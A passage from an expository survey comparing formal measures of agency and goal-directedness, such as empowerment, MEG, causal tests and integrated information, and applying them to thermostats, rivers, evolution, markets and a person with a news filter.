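The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different observations the system could bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in an introduction also called *Empowerment*. Suppose a mouse on a grid knows which square it is on and can move in four directions or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With two moves, it can reach 13 squares in the open (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits).

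Uncertain outcomes reduce empowerment. For the mouse on the icy floor, slipping cuts it from one bit to 0.19.

A system's empowerment also depends on what it can sense. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result. In one of their simulations, an agent could sense only which of 16 directions a signal was coming from, so its empowerment couldn't exceed 4 bits. When it started next to the source, it could reach that limit in four moves. When it started 20 squares away, four moves couldn't change the direction much, and the best set of actions the search found gave it 2.81 bits.

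A system's empowerment also depends on what the observer assumes the system knows. Suppose a lever turns a light on in half of all rooms and off in the other half. A mouse that can't tell the rooms apart has no empowerment, because pulling the lever makes the light no more likely to be on than off, while a mouse that knows which kind of room it is in has one bit.

Above all, measuring empowerment requires someone to specify which of the system's variables are its actions. An observer could call a stone's temperature its action and its temperature a minute later its observation. Heating or cooling the stone now strongly affects its temperature a minute later, so the stone would have high empowerment. The formula doesn't define an action, so it can't rule this out. It also gives a completely paralysed person zero empowerment if the observer counts only muscle movements as actions.

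Even with sensible actions, empowerment doesn't depend on what the system actually does. A mouse that plans a route to the cheese, one that wanders at random and one that never leaves its square all have 2.32 bits of empowerment in the open. Klyubin and colleagues say explicitly that empowerment measures potential. They proposed it as a general-purpose goal, not as a test of agency, because a creature does well to keep its options open, other things being equal.

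This suggests testing instead whether a system moves towards places where it has more empowerment. Salge and colleagues hypothesize that evolved organisms with no specific goal behave as if they were doing this. But a system with a specific goal can appear to fail the test. If the cheese is in the corner, a hungry mouse will give up 0.74 bits of empowerment to get it.

### Influence in both directions

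A system that affects its surroundings but never responds to them doesn't seem to be an agent either. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the missing quality *plasticity*, which is how much a system's observations influence its actions. They calculate it by adding up, over time, how much the observations so far reveal about each new action that the earlier actions don't:

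Plasticity = Σ I(observations so far; next action | earlier actions)

The mouse that can see which side the cheese is on, with both sides equally likely, goes there eight times in ten. Each run adds 0.28 bits of plasticity. The frozen program that always heads right got the highest possible MEG score, but it has no plasticity because its observations don't affect what it does.

An agent's observations are the environment's outputs, and its actions are the environment's inputs, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment. When two people play poker, one player's power to affect the other's play equals the other's plasticity.

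Abel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of influence limit each other. Over a given period, a system's plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of possible observations or the number of possible actions, whichever is smaller. For a mouse that can only pull a lever or not, and see a light on or off, the total over ten steps is at most 10 bits. If its actions account for 7 bits of what it sees, its observations can account for at most 3 bits of what it does.

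They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing new from it. Across the rooms in between, the mouse gradually gains control of the light and learns less from it.

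Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. The trade-off concerns the influence a system actually has, not the potential influence that Klyubin and colleagues measure. If the suggested definition also uses actual influence, it gives strange results. For example, a doorbell rings when a visitor presses the button, and whether it rings affects whether the visitor presses again. If the bell works perfectly, the presses so far completely determine whether it rings, so the ringing adds no information beyond the presses and the bell's empowerment is zero. If a loose wire makes the bell fail now and then, its empowerment becomes positive, and the definition counts it as an agent.

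A mouse that never chooses at random has the same problem as the working doorbell. Abel and colleagues discuss the reverse problem, that no system has any plasticity in a completely predictable environment, and suggest measuring the effect of observations on a system's memory or beliefs rather than on its actions. Using potential influence would count the mouse as an agent again, but it would also count the working doorbell and nearly everything else that responds to its surroundings and can affect them.

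### Ninety-seven simulated brains

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) came closest to testing directly whether such measures agree. Its automata were small networks of on/off units, with up to five sensors, four internal units and three motors. Simulated evolution shaped their wiring for the task of following a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns.

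The task had three versions. In the easiest, each of two symbols always had the same meaning. In the second, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so it helped an automaton to work them out and remember them. The third had four possible symbols with changing meanings. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one automaton from each final generation. Of these 150 automata, 97 completed every training path: 50 in the easiest version, 31 in the second and 16 in the third. Albantakis compared only these 97, which had very different wiring even though they had all succeeded at their task.

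Some measures used recordings of the automata running. Others used interventions that put each network into every possible state, including those it never entered on its own. A correlation of 1 in the table means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction (A*) and autonomy (A), both from recordings | 0.85 |
| Autonomy from recordings and from interventions | 0.70 |
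| Self-prediction from recordings and from interventions | 0.78 |
| Self-prediction and autonomy, both from interventions | 0.93 |
| Self-prediction and the entropy of the network's activity | 0.99 |

The measures agree less than these figures suggest. The two intervention measures have almost the same formula, so their correlation of 0.93 is expected. The correlation of 0.99 means that, among these automata, self-prediction measures little more than how varied a network's activity is.

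The 0.85 mostly reflects differences between tasks, because autonomy from recordings hardly varied among automata with the same task. It was close to zero bits in the easiest version of the task and about one bit in the other two. In the version with two changing symbols, the extra bit was probably the automaton's memory of which symbol meant "left". The measure therefore showed which task an automaton had evolved for, but very little about how its network worked.

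That extra bit also depended on how far back the calculation went. Albantakis included the sensors' last four states and notes that the bit might disappear with a longer history, because the automaton had learned the symbol's meaning through its sensors. By the same reasoning, a woman who follows her late mother's advice would count as less autonomous the further back an observer's records go.

The clearest disagreement involved the measure that Albantakis takes to capture agency itself. This is the share of the direct causes of an automaton's movements that lies in its internal units instead of its sensors. The share varied widely within every version of the task and didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One automaton from the easiest version had a high share but low autonomy as measured by interventions. Another from the same version had a low share but middling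 autonomy, so the two measures rank these automata in opposite order.

Albantakis also calculated *integrated information*, a quantity from a theory of consciousness that measures how far a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. It is zero for any network whose internal units don't influence one another in a loop, however well the network performs. Networks with and without such loops evolved in all three versions of the task. Integrated information did not clearly correlate with measures of how little information flows into a system from outside, although both are supposed to show how separate a system is from its surroundings.

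Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' test and MEG would give two such systems the same score. Albantakis didn't include either test and reported no figures for empowerment, so the evidence of disagreement comes from a single family of measures.

### Does the system change its own rules?

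Each automaton's wiring stayed fixed throughout its life, and only evolution changed it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* would exclude all 97 for this reason, provided the observer counts the wiring as the rule for processing information. The paper sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R, apart from random noise:

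- **Class I:** R = αI. The system has no memory and only scales its input, so anyone who knows the scaling can work out the input from the output. Simple reflexes are supposed to belong here.
- **Class II:** R = T(I). The system transforms its input in a way that nobody can reverse, and it may have a memory, but the rule T never changes.
- **Class III:** R = Tₜ(I), with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R). The system's own outputs change the rule it will use next.

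Only Class III systems can be agents, though the paper doesn't claim that all of them are. Its example of Class II is a simulated *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. Its example of Class III is a memristor with added controls that slowly adjust its sensitivity in response to its recent activity.

The paper compares the ordinary memristor with the adaptive one by feeding each a regular wave and plotting output against input. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traces the same loop, which shows memory, while the adaptive one's loop gradually drifts as its rule changes. When the input switches back and forth between positive and negative, the ordinary memristor's delay stays constant and the adaptive one's grows.

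Another of the paper's tests is less convincing. It gradually speeds up the wave from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and checks whether the strength of the response changes. The adaptive memristor's response grows, while the ordinary memristor's response settles at a constant level. But the paper also places in Class II low-pass filters, which weaken fast signals more than slow ones. Speeding up the wave would change a filter's response too, even though the filter's rule is fixed, so a changing response isn't enough to show that a system belongs in Class III.

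The boundary between the two lower classes is also unclear. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are two names for the same device. Class II seems right, because nobody can work out a room's exact temperature just from knowing that the heating is on. This doesn't affect the paper's conclusion about thermostats, since neither class meets its condition for agency. The adaptive memristor does meet the condition, so an AI that used the hierarchy to look for people could rule out thermostats but not all electrical components.

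## Do the tests agree about thermostats, bottle caps, rivers, evolution and markets?

A thermostat is simple enough to put through most of the tests by hand. Suppose one reads "cold" ten times and "hot" ten times, and always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is hot.

### One thermostat in full

To use the method of Orseau and colleagues, an observer needs a likelihood for each description. Let the only candidate goal be a comfortable room. Each reading then has one best response, and the formula for an agent with an unknown error rate gives 20 correct responses a likelihood of 1/21. The device formula treats each situation separately, with its own error rate. Ten identical responses to "cold" get 1/11 and ten identical responses to "hot" get another 1/11, so the whole record gets 1/121. With equal priors,

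P(agent | record) = (1/21) ÷ (1/21 + 1/121) = 121/142 ≈ 0.85

The device description does worse only because it has two unknown error rates and the agent description has one. An observer could list the four possible rules that connect two readings to two responses, and give each rule a single error rate for both temperatures. Two of these rules fit the record well, the correct one with an error rate near zero and its opposite with an error rate near one. The device likelihood rises to about 1/42, and the probability of agency falls to 0.67. If the observer also lists four goals to match the four rules (comfort, discomfort, constant heating and no heating), the two descriptions make identical predictions and the probability of agency is exactly 0.5.

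These figures don't converge with more evidence. After 200 correct responses, the first calculation gives 0.98, while the other two still give 0.67 and 0.5.

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Of the three calculations, only the one with matching lists also gives a borderline result.

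The thermostat's MEG for a comfortable room is 0.69 nats per decision, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. Its optimisation power depends on what the observer counts. It is 2 bits if the observer counts rules, because the thermostat's rule is the only one of the four that does so well. If the observer instead counts sequences of 20 responses, it is 20 bits, because only one of the roughly one million possible sequences matches the thermostat's performance. The thermostat's empowerment is 1 bit if the heater completely determines whether the next reading is hot or cold.

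Two modified thermostats make it clearer what these numbers measure. One has a cooler in place of its heater. The other has a coin toss in place of its sensor, so it responds correctly half the time at each temperature.

| Measure | Working thermostat | Cooler instead of heater | Coin toss instead of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "agent", separate error rates | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Probability of "agent", four rules | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
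| MEG per decision (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Optimisation power among the four rules (bits) | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the cooler installed, the thermostat makes a cold room colder every time, but the probability of agency doesn't change. The formula allows error rates up to one, so a system that always does the opposite of what its goal requires scores as well as one that never makes a mistake. Excluding error rates above one half would fix this. The coin toss's score of 0.66 is harder to justify, and comes from the extra error rate in the device description. Empowerment stays at 1 bit throughout because it measures what the heater or cooler could do to the room, regardless of how well they are controlled.

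Installing the cooler is also the experiment Kenton and colleagues describe, and the thermostat fails it unless its designers count as part of the system. The thermostat also fails the self-maintenance test.

The thermostat and the room together count as one optimising system under the definition in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), because the temperature recovers after someone briefly opens a window. Flint also asks how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, but a microscopic change to a ball rolling into a valley generally won't send it somewhere else.

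### A bottle cap

Filan's bottle cap was meant as a counterexample to definitions that compare what happens with and without a system, and it is also a problem for MEG. (In a review of *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan gives Abram Demski between half and all of the credit for the example.)

Suppose the bottle gets 20 knocks, and each time the cap could stay on or come loose. It always stays on. Even if the observer can't define the goal in terms of the cap's own actions, they can choose "the water stays in the bottle", and the cap scores 0.69 nats per knock.

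A better reply is that the cap has only one option, which is to stay on. Its highest possible score is then log 1, which is zero. But MacDermott and colleagues take the list of options as given, so the observer has to decide whether "come loose" belongs on it.

The Bayesian comparison has a similar weakness. With one situation and one goal, both descriptions give the 20 knocks a likelihood of 1/21, so the probability that the cap is an agent is 0.5. If the observer adds the device "never moves" and gives it half the weight of all devices, the probability drops to 1/12. If the observer then adds an agent that never makes mistakes and gives it half the weight of all agents, the probability returns to 0.5.

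The causal test is less likely to misclassify objects such as the bottle cap as agents. The cap wouldn't grip any harder if a knock became more likely to spill the water, though its designer might have made it tighter. Flint's definition excludes the cap too. Filan considers agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

### A river and a dam

Most rivers reach the sea, and a river that meets a dam may reach it by another route. The University of Kentucky's *The Tao of the River* explains this without mentioning goals. Rain that the soil can't absorb runs downhill. Water flows more efficiently in a channel than in a thin sheet, and it erodes the channels it uses, so later water tends to follow them. The sea is usually the lowest point, but no physical law requires water to reach it, and a large minority of river systems drain into the interiors of continents.

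Those inland rivers help distinguish a mechanical rule from a goal. Suppose an observer records 20 forks on different rivers, and the water always takes the lower branch. If that branch always leads to the sea, "takes the lower branch" and "wants to reach the sea" both have a likelihood of 1/21. If five of the lower branches lead to inland lakes, the mechanical rule still has a likelihood of 1/21, but the goal hypothesis is wrong at five forks, so the odds are 15,504 to 1 in favour of the device. MEG for reaching the sea falls from 0.69 to 0.13 nats per fork.

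Flint's definition accepts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system, so it should accept a river too. Flint notes that a barrier would stop the ball unless a robot were there to lift it over. A river is robust to some barriers without a robot, because more water keeps arriving and the level behind a dam rises until the water flows over or around it.

Suppose a river forks, and the left branch starts lower and leads through a gap in the hills to the sea. An engineer dams the gap but leaves the fork alone. A traveller who knew about the dam would turn right, but the water keeps going left, so at this stage the river isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test.

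But the valley behind the dam slowly fills until the lake reaches the fork, and the river then takes the right branch to the sea. Its course now depends on what lies at the far end of each branch. The river even seems to pass the check that a system should stop responding when its choice has no effect. If pumps carried the water to the sea whichever branch it took, the valley would never fill and the dam would not change the river's course.

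The theorem behind the test doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only decisions adapt in this way. An observer could reject the river by adding the lake's level to the variables and holding it fixed, since the dam then makes no difference at the fork. But holding a mouse's memory fixed would stop the mouse from adapting too, because its memory carries the results of earlier runs, much as the lake carries the results of the water's earlier journeys back to the fork.

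The engineer could separate them with a different experiment, by leaving the left branch open but leading it into a desert basin where the water evaporates as fast as it arrives. The water would not back up, so the river would never turn right, which would show that it isn't adapting to whether it reaches the sea.

Slow erosion doesn't look much like seeking the sea either. According to EarthDate's *The Shape of Water*, a river's bends can grow more and more extreme before the water cuts a straighter path. Something trying to reach the sea by a short route wouldn't lengthen its route for years.

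A river also partly maintains itself, since its flow cuts the channel that concentrates the flow. But when the flow weakens, the erosion weakens too. The river doesn't compensate for the threat to its channel, so it fails the self-maintenance test for the same reason as a candle flame.

### Natural selection

Writers on AI safety often describe evolution as an optimiser. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* objects to this, using a definition from the influential 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. By that definition, an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The 2019 paper itself counts evolution as an optimiser.

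The post makes three objections and calls the first weak. The first is that evolution is just the change in how common different genes are, not a separate thing that acts on organisms. The second is that nothing in nature explicitly represents "fitness". The third is that evolution can go in circles, as it seems to do with the throat colours of side-blotched lizards, whereas something climbing towards a fixed goal would never return to where it started.

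The replies answer the second objection well. One gives a line of code that, when repeated, produces better and better estimates of 1/√x. The code minimises an error that it never calculates, so an optimiser doesn't need to represent its objective explicitly. The same reply suggests that the 2019 paper required explicit representation to exclude objectives invented afterwards, which would make even a rock an optimiser. A looser condition could also exclude them, namely that someone can work out the objective by inspecting the process without running it first.

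On cycles, the replies point out that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also faced a changing opponent. The post's author agreed that AlphaZero's training should count as optimisation under any reasonable definition, and gave up the idea that evolution is a separate kind of process. Another reply describes evolution as a local optimiser, which improves a population as long as its surroundings stay fairly constant.

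The lizards also show how much the result depends on which goals the observer lists. Suppose there are three colours, and the most common colour changes in a fixed order for 21 generations. If the observer lists only goals such as "be orange", the test favours a device whose next colour depends on its current one over an agent by about 900,000 to 1. If the only goal listed is "have the colour that does best against the current one", the test favours the agent by about 2,100 to 1.

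MEG changes in the same way. It is zero for any fixed preference among the colours, but log 3, or 1.10 nats per generation, if the utility function may also depend on the current colour. MacDermott and colleagues allow this. They give the example of a system that receives instructions, whose goal-directedness an observer can fully recognise only if the utility function may depend on the instruction.

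A lineage passes the causal test, given enough generations. If birds became better at spotting brown moths than grey ones, later moths would tend to be greyer. If colour stopped affecting survival, that response would stop.

Flint calls life on Earth an optimising system and allows the target to be a repeating cycle. The example given is a satellite in orbit, but Flint writes elsewhere in the same essay that a satellite isn't an optimising system, because a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. The lizards would pass Flint's test only if a disturbed population returned to its old cycle.

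### A market price

Suppose buyers want 100 − 10P units of a good when the price is £P, and sellers offer 10P units. At £5 both figures are 50, so the market clears. A computer sets the price each day, raising it by 2 pence for every unit of shortage and lowering it by 2 pence for every unsold unit. If the price starts at £9, buyers want 10 units and sellers offer 90, so the price falls by £1.60 to £7.40. Each day the gap between the price and £5 shrinks by 40%.

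This price is an optimising system in Flint's sense, because it returns to £5 after any moderate disturbance. But if the computer changes the price by 10 pence per unit, the price falls from £9 to £1, rises back to £9 the next day, and keeps alternating forever. It fails Flint's test because it doesn't return to a target.

If the observer records only whether each price change is up or down, MEG gives both computers the same score, 0.69 nats per change. Both always move the price in the better direction, although the second never brings it any closer to £5. In the Bayesian comparison, the price is equivalent to the thermostat, with "shortage" and "surplus" in place of "cold" and "hot". Ten shortages and ten surpluses would therefore give the same range of probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.85.

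The result of the causal test depends on how the price is set. Suppose the government introduces rationing, so that price no longer affects how much anyone buys. A computer programmed to cut the price while goods remain unsold would keep cutting it, but a human seller who noticed that the cuts had no effect would stop. Kenton and colleagues count a price-setting firm as an agent. If the firm's choices were left out of the causal graph, the price itself would be labelled a decision instead.

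### The verdicts side by side

A dagger (†) marks a verdict from a test's own authors. The other verdicts come from applying the published definitions to the cases just described.

| Test | Thermostat | Bottle cap | River | Natural selection | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison (probability of "agent") | Borderline†; 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.08 to 0.5 | Near 0 to 0.5 | Near 0 to near 1 | 0.5 to 0.85 |
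| Causal experiments | No†; yes with its designers† | No; yes with its designers | No at first; apparently yes once the valley fills | Yes, over generations | Yes if sellers set it; no if a fixed rule does |
| MEG (nats per choice) | 0.69 | 0 or 0.69 | 0.13 or 0.69 for reaching the sea | 0 or 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Flint's optimising system | Yes, with the room | No† | Yes | Life on Earth, yes†; a population, if it recovers | Yes, if it moves in small steps |
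| Markov blanket | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No clear boundary | No clear boundary |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 | No agreed action | No agreed action | Positive |

It is doubtful that a river has a Markov blanket, because water streams through it much as gas streams from a candle flame, which Friston says has no Markov blanket. Self-maintenance is the only test on which all five systems get the same result. They all fail it, because none of them has anything to lose in the sense the test requires.

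### Why the verdicts differ

Many of the splits come from a few choices that researchers make before they look at any particular system.

A test can consider only what a system did, or also what it would have done. A test that uses only the thermostat's record can't show whether the thermostat could have coped with a cooler, because the record is the same either way. Flint classes a neural network that identifies faces in images as an AI system but not an optimising system. A network that always named the right person would still get the maximum MEG score for being correct, since MEG doesn't require a system to tend to recover from disturbance.

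Researchers also disagree about whether to consider a system's history. Kenton and colleagues often include the process that created the system, but Flint leaves it out when considering a tree. Natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of this particular tree. Whether the thermostat and the bottle cap pass the causal test depends on including how they were created.

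Time matters most for the river and for natural selection. Flint suggests stating a time limit because every optimising system eventually breaks down. A time limit would also help with the causal test, but for a different reason: "the river doesn't adapt within a day" and "the river adapts within ten years" can both be true.

The market price depends on what is inside the system. A computer and a human seller could produce identical prices for years and still react differently to rationing. An experiment can reveal the difference without anyone opening the computer, but only if somebody thinks to try rationing, whereas inspecting the code would reveal it straight away. That is a good practical argument for Filan's position, even for people who think agency is ultimately about behaviour.

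Finally, some tests can't be applied until the system has a boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, which suits a thermostat but not natural selection. Flint avoids the problem by not asking which part does the optimising, just as nobody asks whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Kenton and colleagues doubt that redirecting a system towards a new target, as Flint suggests, could identify its decisions, because changing almost any variable in a causal graph changes the outcome.

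Disciplines disagree in similar ways. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how four fields would treat a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists model each part of its body as something like a thermostat that returns to a set density while material spreads to neighbouring parts, and they call this minimal agency. Developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behaviour. Computer scientists see an optimisation algorithm without "true" agency, and cognitive scientists see no agency because the organism has no memory system and doesn't represent its goals.

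Hallgren concludes that each field has chosen the model that best predicts what it cares about, and that none has discovered an inherent property of the slime mould. Hallgren is probably right about the word "agent", but some of the disagreement is about facts. For example, on Hallgren's account, the cognitive scientists' model implies that a slime mould can't learn from one maze how to do better in the next, which researchers could test with a second maze.

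## How many agents do the tests find in a system made of parts?

Control theorists can model a slime mould as many small thermostats, but that doesn't settle whether it is many agents, one agent or both. The same question arises for cells in a body and people in a firm. Tests can also agree on the number of agents but disagree on where each one ends. Two tests may each find one agent in a room, for example, but one identifies it as a woman and the other as the woman together with her phone.

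Suppose Ana gets her news on a phone with a filter that selects which stories she sees. She chooses what to read, and the filter keeps learning from her choices.

### The colouring rule

After labelling the decisions and utilities in a causal graph, Kenton and colleagues group them into agents by colour. Their algorithm picks an uncoloured decision or utility and gives a new colour to it and to everything it connects to through terminal arrows, followed in either direction. Each colour stands for one agent, so two decisions belong to the same agent if they serve the same utility or if a chain of other decisions and utilities links them.

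If the filter's designers train it to maximise Ana's screen time, while Ana wants to be well informed, no terminal arrow links her decision or utility to the filter's. The rule therefore finds two agents, with the boundary between Ana and the filter. If the designers instead train the filter to keep Ana well informed, both decisions serve one utility and get the same colour. The rule then finds only one agent, so making the phone more helpful stops it from counting as a separate agent.

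Under this rule, a firm's staff are likewise one agent if they respond only to a shared bonus, and many agents if each responds only to their own bonus.

### A human and a robot with one goal

Kenton and colleagues point out that the colouring rule fails in the *assistance game*. In this game, a human and a robot make two decisions each, and all four decisions affect a single utility that they share. The human knows their own preferences. The robot decides after watching what the human does, but can't see those preferences. The first algorithm draws the right arrows, but the colouring rule assigns all four decisions to one agent because it assumes that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent.

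A simplified case shows why treating Ana and the filter as one agent is a mistake. Each morning she wants either politics or sport, with equal probability. She taps or swipes, the filter receives only the gesture, and both score 1 if it shows the kind of story she wants. If the filter ignores her gestures, she can't raise her score by choosing them carefully, and if she gestures at random, the filter can't raise its score by using her gestures. Since neither can do better by changing alone, they can get stuck with the right story only half the time. A single agent in control of both decisions would get it right every time.

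Kenton and colleagues suggest, without working out the details, that a condition called *sufficient recall* might separate such agents. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own policies never form a loop. Here they do, because the best gesture for "politics" depends on how the filter reads gestures, and the best reading depends on which gestures Ana uses. Hammond and colleagues note that sufficient recall depends only on the structure of the game, so an algorithm could check it without further experiments.

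The condition would still give some wrong answers. If the filter had direct access to what Ana wanted, the loop would disappear and the rule would merge Ana and the filter again. And if Ana wrote herself a coded note and then forgot the code, her writing and her reading would form a loop, so she would count as two agents. The rule would also have to select the smallest number of agents, because a single decision can't form a loop and so always passes when counted as a separate agent.

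### When can a group count as one agent?

The more recent *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts with separate decisions. In this paper, a group of them can count as one agent when a simpler causal model, with a single rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts the effects of interventions. On this approach, Ana and a helpful filter are two agents in the detailed model. They are also one agent in the simpler model if they coordinate, but not if they are stuck ignoring each other.

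The paper also avoids a problem with treating utilities as variables. One agent might want as many bicycles in the world as possible while another wants as few as possible. If the graph has one variable for the number of bicycles, the colouring rule would merge the two agents. Giving each agent its own utility variable would keep them separate, but the two variables would be linked by definition, which Kenton and colleagues advise against. Jørgensen and colleagues instead make a utility a function of the variables in the graph, so two agents can care about the same variable in opposite ways.

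They prove that describing an actor-critic system as one agent is a valid simplification of describing it as two, as Kenton and colleagues had suggested without giving an argument. They also prove a limit on where new agents can appear when a model is simplified. If none of the detailed mechanisms behind a decision responds to anything, and the simpler model keeps every distinction in the information available to that decision, then the decision can't belong to an agent in any interesting sense.

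Their simulation has 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The baseline prediction is that pollution levels stay the same.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
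|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country that follows its median voter is therefore much easier to predict as a single agent than one that picks a dictator by lot. This comparison depends on the paper's definition, which requires a country's goals to depend only on its own citizens. Without that restriction, a flexible enough model could fit almost any five pollution levels by varying the countries' goals, whether or not the countries behaved like agents.

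### Agents inside agents

Several other tests, such as Krakauer and colleagues' individuality measures, allow one agent to be inside another. These measures score how well a system predicts its own future. Suppose Ana's interest and the filter's profile of her can each be "politics" or "sport", and all four combinations are equally common. The table gives organismal individuality in bits.

| What happens each day | Ana | Filter | Both together |
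|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ana keeps her interest and the filter copies it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When Ana and the filter copy each other, the pair's present state predicts its future, but neither part's state alone predicts that part's future. When Ana keeps her interest, adding the filter doesn't improve the prediction. In most real cases, which lie between these extremes, Ana has a positive score and the pair has a higher one, and the formula doesn't require an observer to choose one.

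Markov blankets, which statistically separate the inside of a system from its outside, also nest easily. If news reaches Ana only through the phone's antenna, then its filter, then its screen, the screen is a blanket between Ana and everything before it. The antenna is a blanket between the outside world and the phone and Ana together. If a neighbour also tells her the news, her blanket has to include her ears. Finding the blankets therefore gives several possible boundaries without determining how many agents there are.

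Under the self-maintenance test, Ana is an agent but the phone is not, because it relies on her to charge it. Many of her cells may also pass, since a white blood cell chasing a bacterium resembles a bacterium swimming towards food, which passes the test.

In an essay in *Biological Theory*, Richard Watson looks for a way to measure whether a whole is more of an agent than its parts. His measure is how well the system resolves conflicts between its parts, especially when that means accepting a short-term loss for a long-term gain. This skill can belong to the whole if the system learns it by changing how the parts relate to one another. Ana and her filter might qualify if they had learned to put up with a week of dull stories that made later ones more useful.

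Ana's behaviour alone can't determine how many agents are inside her. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that any agent, represented as a probability distribution over outcomes, can be split into any number of different subagents. Suppose Ana favours reading over sleeping by odds of 4 to 1. One way to combine n subagents is to multiply their odds and take the nth root, so two subagents with odds of 8 to 1 and 2 to 1 give √16 = 4. Adding a third with odds of 4 to 1 gives the cube root of 64, which is also 4. The paper also notes that a group can suit an agent as a whole but conflict with one of its subagents, such as the desire to sleep.

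### Only one winner

Integrated information theory, the theory of consciousness behind the measure of how far a system's parts constrain one another, doesn't allow systems to overlap. The *exclusion* rule in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) accepts the candidate system with the highest score on this measure and rejects every other candidate that overlaps it. The search repeats on what remains until it has divided the whole universe into separate systems. In an example from *System Integrated Information* (2022), the highest-scoring set has five units, A to E. This rules out the smaller set C, D and E, a larger set that adds G, and the set A, B and H, which shares only A and B with the five-unit set.

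Suppose Ana scores 3, her phone 1 and the pair 2. A test that allows overlaps could accept all three. Under exclusion, only Ana and the phone count as systems, because the pair overlaps Ana and scores less than she does. If a closer connection raised the pair's score to 4, only the pair would count, even though nothing inside Ana had changed.

This is unlikely with today's phones. *System Integrated Information* shows that a system scores lower if its connections have a fault line, and Ana and her phone interact only through a screen, a speaker and taps. The theory should therefore pick out something within her brain.

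The agent found in a person may not even include her eyes and hands. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simulated creature that moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It has two sensors, two motors and a core of three units connected in loops. The sensors only send signals to the core and the motors only receive them, so any system that includes them has no integrated information. The agent therefore consists only of the core, and its sensors and motors technically belong to its environment.

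The creature consists of 72 logic gates, 43 of them in the core. The core has more integrated information when treated as three units than when treated as 43 gates, where the value is only 0.032. Exclusion applies to levels of description as well as to boundaries, so the three units and the gates can't both count. But Albantakis and colleagues could not search every smaller set of gates or every way of grouping them, and one of these might have even more integrated information.

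Systems quite unlike a mouse or a person can also get a high score. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) proves that infinitely many simple deterministic networks of on/off units meet all the theory's requirements, including exclusion, and that there is no upper limit on their integrated information.

### Agents that move and change

Drawing one edge around Ana is difficult because her body constantly replaces its molecules, she moves around, and she might have been somewhere else today. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, object that Krakauer and colleagues' method assigns the same variables to the agent in every possible history. They propose looking for patterns that stretch across space and time. For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, they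 calculate

log [P(whole pattern) ÷ product of P(each part)]

and call the pattern *integrated* if the result is positive for every division. Suppose Ana is on a particular train one day in ten, her phone is on it one day in ten, and they are on it together nine days in a hundred. Dividing the pattern into Ana and her phone gives log₂(0.09 ÷ 0.01), or 3.17 bits. A stranger who travels independently of her would give zero, but her keys would do about as well as her phone.

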